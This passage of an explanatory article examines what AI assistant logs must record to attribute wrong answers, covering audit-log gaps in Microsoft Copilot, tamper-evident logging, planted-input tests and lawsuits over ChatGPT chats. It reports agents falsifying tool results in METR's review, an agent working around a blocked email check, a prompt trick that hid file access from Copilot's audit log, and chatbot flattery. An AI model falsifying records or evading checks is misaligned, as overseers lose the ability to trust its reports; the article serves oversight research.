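| Saved memory | Nothing | "1 memory, from the user's words, rewritten by software in April" |
| Pharmacy's instructions | Nothing | "Present; not shown" |
| Medical web page | A link | A link marked "retrieved; effect on the answer not tested" |
| Authenticity | Nothing | Signature covering all of the above |

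With today's link, the partner sees a short question, a wrong answer and a medical website. The obvious conclusions are that she forgot to mention the blood thinner or that the website is wrong. With the new displays, the partner can also see that other material was present and that one item, a memory, was months old. This doesn't prove that the memory caused the wrong answer, and listing it might draw suspicion away from a badly extracted leaflet.

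The customer opens the extracted text and finds the leaflet's columns in order. Then she opens the memory, which includes the note "User takes only vitamin D tablets", and shares that note but keeps the rest private. She and her partner still can't tell whether the note or the web page produced the "yes", but they can now ask the pharmacy chain to remove the note and run the question again.

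## What must a log contain to support attribution?

To rerun the customer's question without the old note, the pharmacy chain must have kept what the assistant received. An investigator would look for this in the *audit log*, a record of inputs, accesses and actions that lets someone else check what happened. But an audit log can appear to be working and still lack the entry the investigator needs, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

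### A file that was missing from the log

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, technology chief of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing software that relied on Copilot's audit log. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it for that user. Korman found that if he asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log had no record of the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explains that this worked with any file and could happen by chance. An employee who wanted to take confidential documents to a competitor could have hidden the access by adding a sentence to the prompt.

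heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, so the log probably still showed that the user had used Copilot. An entry without a file name is easier to overlook than a missing entry, because the log seems to be working.

Korman reported the problem the same day. By July 10 Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On August 2 Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers did not have to install anything. It said in a call on August 14 that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same flaw a year earlier.

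The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test in which the author asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the log named the files Copilot had used. But a company investigating a leak from before August 18, 2025 can't treat a missing file name as evidence that Copilot didn't use the file. Microsoft didn't issue a CVE number because customers had nothing to install, but they still needed to know that their old logs were unreliable. Nobody has published an estimate of how many entries lacked a file name.

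The flaw suggests that Copilot's software compiled the log's list of files from the references in the answer, not from the files it had opened. An answer can draw on a file without mentioning it, so a log built this way will miss some of the most important inputs. It is safer for the code that opens a file to log it at that moment, whether or not the answer later mentions it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents, with a log entry each time information passes between the places where the agent's software stores it.

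### Evidence for three kinds of cause

A list of opened files shows what an assistant had access to, but not why it gave a wrong answer. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. *System factors* come from how companies built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled its inputs, such as overlooking or misinterpreting something, choosing badly, or carrying out a good choice incorrectly. The term refers to visible faults in the agent's behavior and doesn't assume that the agent thinks as people do.

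One incident can involve all three. If the pharmacy's assistant wrongly approves ibuprofen, the undated memory notes are a system factor, the false web page is a contextual factor, and overlooking the blood thinner in the customer's prescription record is a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues list the records that could reveal each kind of cause:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
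|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's messages and outside information | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the code around the model | Yes | No | No |
| Model's reasoning, answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change history | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Model settings and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

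The table's divisions are too strict in places. For example, an investigator has to read the system prompt to tell whether a model overlooked an instruction in it, so the prompt is also needed to identify some cognitive errors. The table is still useful as a checklist, because a company that keeps only conversations has no direct record of most system factors.

Two of the researchers' examples show why the less obvious records matter. A customer service agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but sometimes the lookup fails because the order database has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the conversation might blame the model, while the tool's error message would show what went wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination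 of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Without the change history, an investigator would not know which changes to test.

The missing records also limit what outsiders can learn about EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot. Public information shows that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the planted commands for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed them anyway.

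### A minimal entry for one answer

To investigate the ibuprofen answer, the pharmacy chain and the AI company would need at least the following between them.

| Field | Question it answers | What is undecidable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context, with role markers | What did the model receive? | Whether a given text could have affected the answer |
| Author and route of each part | Who wrote it, and how did it get there? | Whether the customer typed a message or a link filled it in |
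| Original audio and files | What did the user supply? | Whether the user or the conversion software made a mistake |
| System prompt version | Which standing instructions applied? | Whether a change by the pharmacy preceded the error |
| Memory before and after | What was stored, and did this chat change it? | Whether a harmful note was already there |
| Retrieved text as fetched | What did the web page contain at that moment? | Whether the page was wrong then or changed later |
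| Model version and settings | What produced the answer? | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Output, including reasoning and tool calls | What did the model generate? | Whether the app cut or altered the answer |

To answer the last question, an investigator also needs a copy of what the app displayed, which only the pharmacy chain can keep. Every entry needs a time and an identifier that both companies use, so the investigator can match their records.

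A hash of the context can confirm whether a copy is genuine, but it can't recover lost text, so the log also needs a stored copy. Hashes still save space, because many entries can point to one copy of the same system prompt. In the earlier example of a 9,000-token context, about 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions are the same for every customer. At roughly four characters per token, the other 7,000 take up 28 kilobytes, or 28 gigabytes per million answers before compression, and recordings and photographs need far more.

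A log must record both who wrote each input and how it reached the model. If it recorded only the role, a message from a "Summarize with AI" button would appear to have been written by the user.

A version number for the system prompt is more useful if the log also shows who changed the prompt. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends tying each change to a person and a time, and recording approvals alongside the technical details. It applies the same rule to tool descriptions and document search indexes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. Because the bank had released the chatbot to only some customers at first, it has to work out which version this customer used and who had approved it. A log like this could also have helped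 xAI support its claim that the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt was unauthorized.

The memory field should contain the notes that were available as well as those the software inserted. Suppose the pharmacy's software had saved "started a blood thinner in September" but inserted only the outdated note about vitamin D. An investigator who saw only the context might conclude that the software had never stored the correction. The full memory would show that the software had stored it but failed to retrieve it, which requires a different fix.

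Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want it included. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out because the form of the reasoning varies between models, it may contain private information or trade secrets, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Their design records the action the model proposed, the checks and approvals it went through, and what the software then did. That may be enough to establish who authorized a payment, but the design is poorly suited to tracing a hidden input, because reasoning often mentions inputs that the answer leaves out. Where the deployer can't obtain the reasoning, the provider could store it under the shared identifier.

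### What common logging tools keep by default

Companies that log model calls often use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry's generative AI group began in April 2024 with basic facts about each call, such as the model's name, token count and duration. Version 1.37 later added standard fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages.

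A standard field can still be empty. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* specifies that user input and model output "SHOULD NOT be captured by default", because they can be sensitive and large amounts of data can slow an application. In the current version, according to the software company TrueFoundry, the event that carries the chat history, inputs and outputs is still optional, and some programming languages don't support it yet. A deployer who never changes the setting may log thousands of calls without recording any of their text.

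Leaving the text out by default is reasonable because it protects privacy, and many programmers install these tools only to find slow or expensive requests. But before an incident occurs, the deployer has to turn on the setting that keeps the text, because turning it on afterwards won't recover the missing text.

Even with every logging option on, the log may not contain the whole context. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a record of a call made by the client, here the pharmacy's software. That software can log what it sent, but not a system message that the AI company's server added later.

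Token counts can reveal such a gap. If the AI company reports 9,000 input tokens and the pharmacy's stored text comes to 8,700, the model received about 300 tokens that the pharmacy can't account for. The pharmacy can't tell from the counts what those tokens were, and some may be formatting, but it knows its copy is incomplete and can ask the AI company about them.

### When a missing field prevents a verdict

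In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five things an auditor needs to establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They point out that an auditor checking a rule may find that the agent followed it, that the agent broke it, or that the record is insufficient to tell.

Suppose an agent must get a person's approval before sending customer data. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the other entries whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a certain field and none of the relevant entries contains it, whether the agent complied is undecidable from the log. They acknowledge that the proof is simple. A company can apply the result before launching a product by listing the questions it expects after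 an incident and checking whether its log has the fields needed to answer them.

Real logs often lack the information needed for attribution. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which a program checked existing agent logs against rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

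A log entry can also contain too little. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, an auditor can't tell what information the agent obtained. A log that fully describes each successful action can still omit the failed attempts before it. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the check.

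Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis to assess whether better records would slow agents down. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

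These results are good evidence that an agent can keep detailed records of its tool calls without becoming noticeably slower. They don't cover the overhead of storing whole contexts, recordings and memories. Aegis identifies the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it. A dispute over blame may be about that chain.

### Recovering evidence without a log

Nian and colleagues also describe a method for cases where several agents wrote a text together and the log is missing. During generation, software uses a secret key to slightly change the probabilities of each agent's next words. This leaves a statistical pattern that someone with the keys can later use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers,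 its score for identifying agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods scored no more than 4.2%.

The company has to set up this method in advance, so the method can't help with an ordinary text whose log has disappeared. It can identify the agent that wrote a passage, but not the input that led the agent to write it, such as a planted email that caused bad advice. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't show whether an agent followed the rules or repair a record that someone has altered.

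### Links between an explanation and the records

A log can contain all the relevant texts but omit the connections between them. Suppose an agent pays a bill and gives "in-3" as the source of the account number. If the log doesn't show which document "in-3" refers to, an investigator may be able to guess but can't verify the guess.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction when they read logs. It used saved runs of agents that handled payments at a simulated bank and had to list the labels of the inputs behind each action. The study took one value, such as an account number, from each of 64 actions. It then asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 which earlier records contained the value, and which of those records the agent had cited. The models could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. Only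 some of the tests included a table matching labels to records.

In 28 of the cases, the second question was unanswerable without the table. The results for those cases were:

| Model reading the log | Table provided? | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
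| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it had no trouble searching the log. Without the table, it chose the record that the agent seemed most likely to have cited. Of these guesses, 22 were right and 4 were wrong, but an investigator with the same evidence could not tell which were which.

Asking a second model would not solve the problem, because two matching guesses could be mistaken for confirmation. Without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing labels such as "in-3" with random ones did not reliably stop the guessing. A simple program that searched for exact matches and looked up labels in the table gave the justified answer every time, which meant declining when the table was missing. For questions this narrow, an investigator should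 use such a program and keep language models for tasks that require interpretation.

Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the table, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack one. It covers only 13 kinds of task at a fictional bank, and no human investigators took part. Even with the table, a citation shows only what the agent listed as its source, not whether that document affected the payment.

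The remedy takes little work if the company applies it early enough. Yun and colleagues recommend storing the table of labels alongside the tool calls and their results, the order of events, the user's original request and the agent's own explanation. Anyone who later exports part of the log for a court or an insurer should include the relevant rows of the table.

### Tamper evidence and completeness

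An operator facing blame has a motive to change its log. *Tamper-evident* logs make such changes detectable, usually with a hash chain like the one Xing and colleagues proposed for shared conversations. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so editing, deleting or reordering entries in the middle of the log breaks the chain. Removing the latest entries leaves the chain intact, and an auditor can detect the removal only with a later entry or hash from somewhere else. An operator that controls the whole log could also rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. Someone outside the operator's control therefore needs to hold a recent hash.

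Bindschaedler and colleagues publish such hashes on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. To keep the cost down, their software combines the hashes of a batch of entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, lets an auditor check one entry in a batch of 1,000 with about 10 other hashes, without seeing the other entries. Each batch's published hash also incorporates the previous one, so an auditor can detect a missing batch.

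In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, as well as every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The system encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key and stores them outside the chain, so an operator can disclose three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

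These checks don't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their system protects only the events that reach it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant reads a memory note, fetches a web page and answers, but the software never logs the note. The chain goes directly from the page to the answer, and every hash matches. Copilot's faulty log, which lacked the file's name, would also have passed every check if it had been hash-chained, signed and published on a blockchain.

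Events in a product can also fail to reach the people who read its log. Graslie (2026) warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* that records of Copilot activity stop reaching a company's security software if one subscription setting is off. By default, one commonly used table covers only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log. The data does not show that anything is missing in either case.

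An auditor can catch some errors in an assistant's log by comparing it with an independent record. For example, the server that stores a company's files can keep its own list of what the assistant opened. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work, so that an auditor can tell a phase that never happened from one the software failed to record. These checks help only if the two records don't depend on the same faulty code.

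### What METR could conclude from OpenAI's records

A second record can help measure how complete a log is. For a 2026 investigation of its agents, OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, access to records of a security incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a separate copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

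With these records, METR could reconstruct the main sequence of events, how the agents worked together and the reasons they wrote down. It had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR could not replay that model's decisions to test which inputs had made a difference.

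Hash chains also can't expose the falsified entries, because a chain protects an entry only from later changes and these were false when the software wrote them. A log is harder to falsify if a separate system that the agent can't reach records what each tool does.

The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Even a complete log may lead to wrong conclusions if nobody can check the analysis. This is a practical reason to give log entries consistent fields that an ordinary program can search.

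### Testing a log with planted inputs

The most direct way to test a log is to give the system known inputs and check whether the log records them. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four types of change were missing, including removing the agent's login requirement and switching off one of its conversation logs. Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but in November the researchers found that two were again not being logged reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

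The same approach would work for the inputs behind an answer. A tester could plant a different, easily searchable phrase in each route into the pharmacy's assistant:

| Planted input | What the log should show |
|---|---|
| A remark by a second person during a spoken question | The recording, and the text if the software transcribed it |
| White text in an uploaded leaflet | The extracted text and the original file |
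| A memory note from an earlier chat | The note, its date and the remark it came from |
| A sentence on a test web page, deleted after the answer | The page's text as fetched |
| A message filled in by a link | The message, marked as coming from the link |
| A small change to the system prompt | The old and new versions, the time and the person who made the change |

The tester should run each case several times and, in some runs, ask the assistant not to mention its sources, since that request exposed the flaw in Copilot's log. The tester should also plant some phrases in files that the assistant has no reason to open. If the log lists those files as inputs, readers could suspect an innocent author. Someone who doesn't know what the tester planted should then try to recover each phrase, its author and its route from the log alone.

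To judge a provider's claim that it found nothing, a reader needs to know what share of planted inputs the log misses. In the earlier example, the type of record used misses half of all hidden instructions, so a clean record lowered the reader's suspicion only from 75% to 61%. If all 300 inputs planted in a test appear in the log, the tester can be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 1% of inputs like those. At a miss rate of 1%, a clean record would lower the same reader's suspicion to about 3%.

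That estimate applies only to the routes the tester thought to include and to the version of the software they tested. The two types of change that stopped appearing in Copilot Studio's log had passed Datadog's test a month earlier, so a company would need to repeat the test after each update. It should also let an outsider run some of the tests unannounced, because a company that knows which phrases to expect could make sure its log contains them.

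## Who can obtain the records, and who bears the cost when they are missing?

A log that passes every planted-input test helps an injured person only if the company still has it and hands it over. In the United States, families who blame ChatGPT for deaths are suing OpenAI, and in two of these cases the parties have argued over the chat records.

### The Raine and Adams lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

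In November, OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them but the public could not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued a "full reading" showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described risk factors from years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had built it to act.

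Both sides in this case have the messages but disagree about which ones matter. The family had the strongest privacy interest, but by December 17, 2025, it had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so it wanted more disclosure than the company had first provided.

The estate of Suzanne Adams started with much less. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that he had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats with ChatGPT, which affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. The public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself. The estate's lawsuit, filed that December, alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the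 full chat history.

Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate had no account or phone containing the conversations and depended on what her son had chosen to film. The missing chats could help either side, since they might show ChatGPT encouraging violence or urging him to get help. Without the logs, Edelson, who also represents this estate, could only predict in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that they would document a pattern "in detail".

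### Where the cases stand

Both lawsuits are now among 12 cases against OpenAI that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3. OpenAI supported the coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a trial judge took over. During the pause, the parties still had to discuss incomplete answers to requests for evidence, but neither side could file a motion to force disclosure.

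By August the group was before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case in favour of the state one. He reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and that these may differ between suicide and violence towards others. The federal case may also affect access to the chats, because Soelberg's estate represents the account holder and so may be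 able to consent to the release of chats that his mother's estate can only ask a court to order.

### Memory and instructions as evidence

The plaintiffs' allegations extend beyond the visible messages. The petition in the San Francisco Superior Court file alleges that ChatGPT's "persistent memory" stockpiled intimate details and fostered dependence. The Soelberg estate alleges that memory features deepened his psychosis. According to Courthouse News, the complaint in the Adams case alleges that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises and instructed it to keep conversations going when danger arose.

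The messages alone aren't enough to test these claims. The plaintiffs would also need the saved memories and summaries as they stood on each date, the system prompts, and a record of which notes the software inserted into which chats. According to the petition, "terabytes" of electronic evidence are expected, which could include all of this. But the February order doesn't mention memories or system prompts, and press reports of the two cases mention them only when describing the allegations. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has produced them.

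Another parent, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias may have raised the idea each time, or the model may have picked it up from its own earlier replies or from a memory that the software inserted into every session. These explanations would place different amounts of responsibility on the product's design, and word counts can't show which is right. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help has a similar limit, since it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote between them.

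### What the full exchange changed in Walters v. OpenAI

A complete set of messages can sometimes be enough to decide who is to blame. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. It produced a false account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company.

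Read by itself, the false paragraph is a plain accusation of a crime, but the court also had the messages around it. Riehl had first pasted in passages from the real complaint, and ChatGPT had summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link, it warned him that it could not open links and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. ChatGPT produced the false account after these warnings. Riehl testified that he soon established it was untrue, and he never published it.

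The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not proved fault or recoverable harm, so OpenAI would have won even if such a reader had taken the output as fact.

The full exchange changed what the false statement meant to Riehl, the only person who read it. It did not explain why ChatGPT invented the accusation, but the court did not need to know that. A system prompt or a memory would have added little, because Riehl never saw those. The Raine and Adams cases depend partly on why ChatGPT responded as it did over many months, so a transcript may not settle them, even though one could settle *Walters*.

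### Who can demand someone else's chats

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store communications from disclosing their contents. It has exceptions for warrants and for the user's consent, but none for civil lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that the Act probably covers chatbot companies, but notes that no reported decision had directly addressed the question.

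A litigant can often avoid the problem by asking the other party for the records instead of the chatbot company. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a court ruled that the city controlled text messages held by a pager company, because the city could request them. It ordered the city to authorise their release. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy chain in the running example might have to obtain any records its contract lets it request from the AI company.

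This route doesn't help when the user is dead or outside the lawsuit, as with Soelberg in his mother's case. But two recent orders suggest that courts will sometimes require the chatbot company to hand over or unseal such chats.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), she asked for his complete chat logs and account activity. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to give her lawyers the logs. Like Adams, who had not taken part in her son's chats, she had not taken part in her ex-boyfriend's, but she said she was in immediate danger, which may explain why the court acted quickly.

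The second order concerns the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which asked the court to keep the shooter's chat logs secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the logs secret and set their release for December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

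OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act and on Canadian privacy law. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. This leaves open whether the Act can ever apply to chatbots, so another company could still make the argument with better support, but it weakens the claim that federal law forbids disclosure.

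Lawyers' own chats have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, writers suing the company attached some ChatGPT outputs to their complaint, and OpenAI sought the rest of their lawyers' prompts. Colorado Lawyer explains that the trial judge protected the unpublished prompts because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about the case. A court reached a similar result when Anthropic sought music publishers' test prompts. In 2026, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's records on the same ground, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

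The rule protects legal work, but it can also conceal how many attempts it took to get a shocking output. A judge could reduce this problem by requiring disclosure of the number of attempts but not their text, though the rulings don't require this.

### Privacy, deletion and the New York Times orders

Records often disappear before anyone thinks to request them. OpenAI has usually erased chats within about 30 days after users delete them. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the AI company keeps no copy of their requests. If the pharmacy chain has such an agreement and doesn't keep its own log, nobody will have the context when the customer complains.

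In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling copyright cases brought by the New York Times and others, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or developers with zero-retention agreements. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, objected that indefinite retention "fundamentally conflicts" with its privacy commitments. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September.

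Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of the logs. The company had proposed 20 million anonymised conversations but then wanted to produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

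Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists three safeguards that satisfied Stein: the sample was much smaller than the full collection, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs. He also reasoned that because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded.

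That reasoning applies better to the user than to the other people in a log. Soelberg's mother had no say in his choice to write about her in his chats. Someone who emails a colleague doesn't expect the colleague's assistant to add the message to its context. A fuller record is better evidence, but it also exposes more people who never agreed to be in it.

The New York safeguards would also work less well for investigating a single incident. With a large anonymous sample, investigators can measure how often a model reproduces articles. To explain one answer about ibuprofen, they need that customer's record with the medical details intact, because those details are the evidence. Limiting who may read the record would protect the customer better here than anonymising it.

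Cost is a stronger objection to producing records in bulk than to a request about one account. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes an earlier ruling in which Wang refused to make the Times produce records of its own AI use. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would take more than 1,300 hours and cost at least $1 million. That is about a minute and $12.50 per entry. At that rate, reviewing 500 entries from one account would cost about $6,250, which is modest in a case about a death.

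Stored chats can also put the privacy of people who never sue at risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside contractors review millions of conversations. The court has not yet tested that claim, but when a company keeps more chats for investigators, there are also more for its contractors to read and hackers to steal.

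### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

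An ordinary chat assistant usually falls outside these categories, though the pharmacy's assistant might fall within them if regulators treated it as a medical device. Even then, Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't explicitly require logging of the whole context. Regulators can demand the logs, but the Act doesn't give an injured customer the same right.

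Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the logging duty does not yet apply to anyone in December 2026.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers injured people more protection. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover claims about reputation, like Walters's.

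Normally the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 9 lets someone with a plausible claim ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

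Suppose the pharmacy's customer bleeds after following the assistant's advice to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. She shows the court the answer and her medical records, and asks for the record of the assistant's context. If the pharmacy chain has that record and withholds it, the court presumes a defect. She still has to show that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes this too if the injury is typical of such a defect. The chain could respond with evidence that she had started taking ibuprofen before she asked the assistant.

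A log that never existed is a harder case, because the company doesn't have it "at its disposal". The directive's preamble partly deals with this by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack a logging function required by EU or national law. But if the AI Act's logging duty doesn't yet apply, or the assistant isn't high-risk, there may be no such requirement. The customer would then have to rely on a separate rule for cases of excessive technical difficulty, which requires her to show that a defect or causal link is at least likely. A company that keeps no log could therefore be in a better position than one that keeps a log and refuses to disclose it.

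### California and US federal rules

Three California laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 deal with harm from AI, but none requires a company to keep the context of an ordinary chat. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and, from July 2027, to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't give the injured person any evidence.

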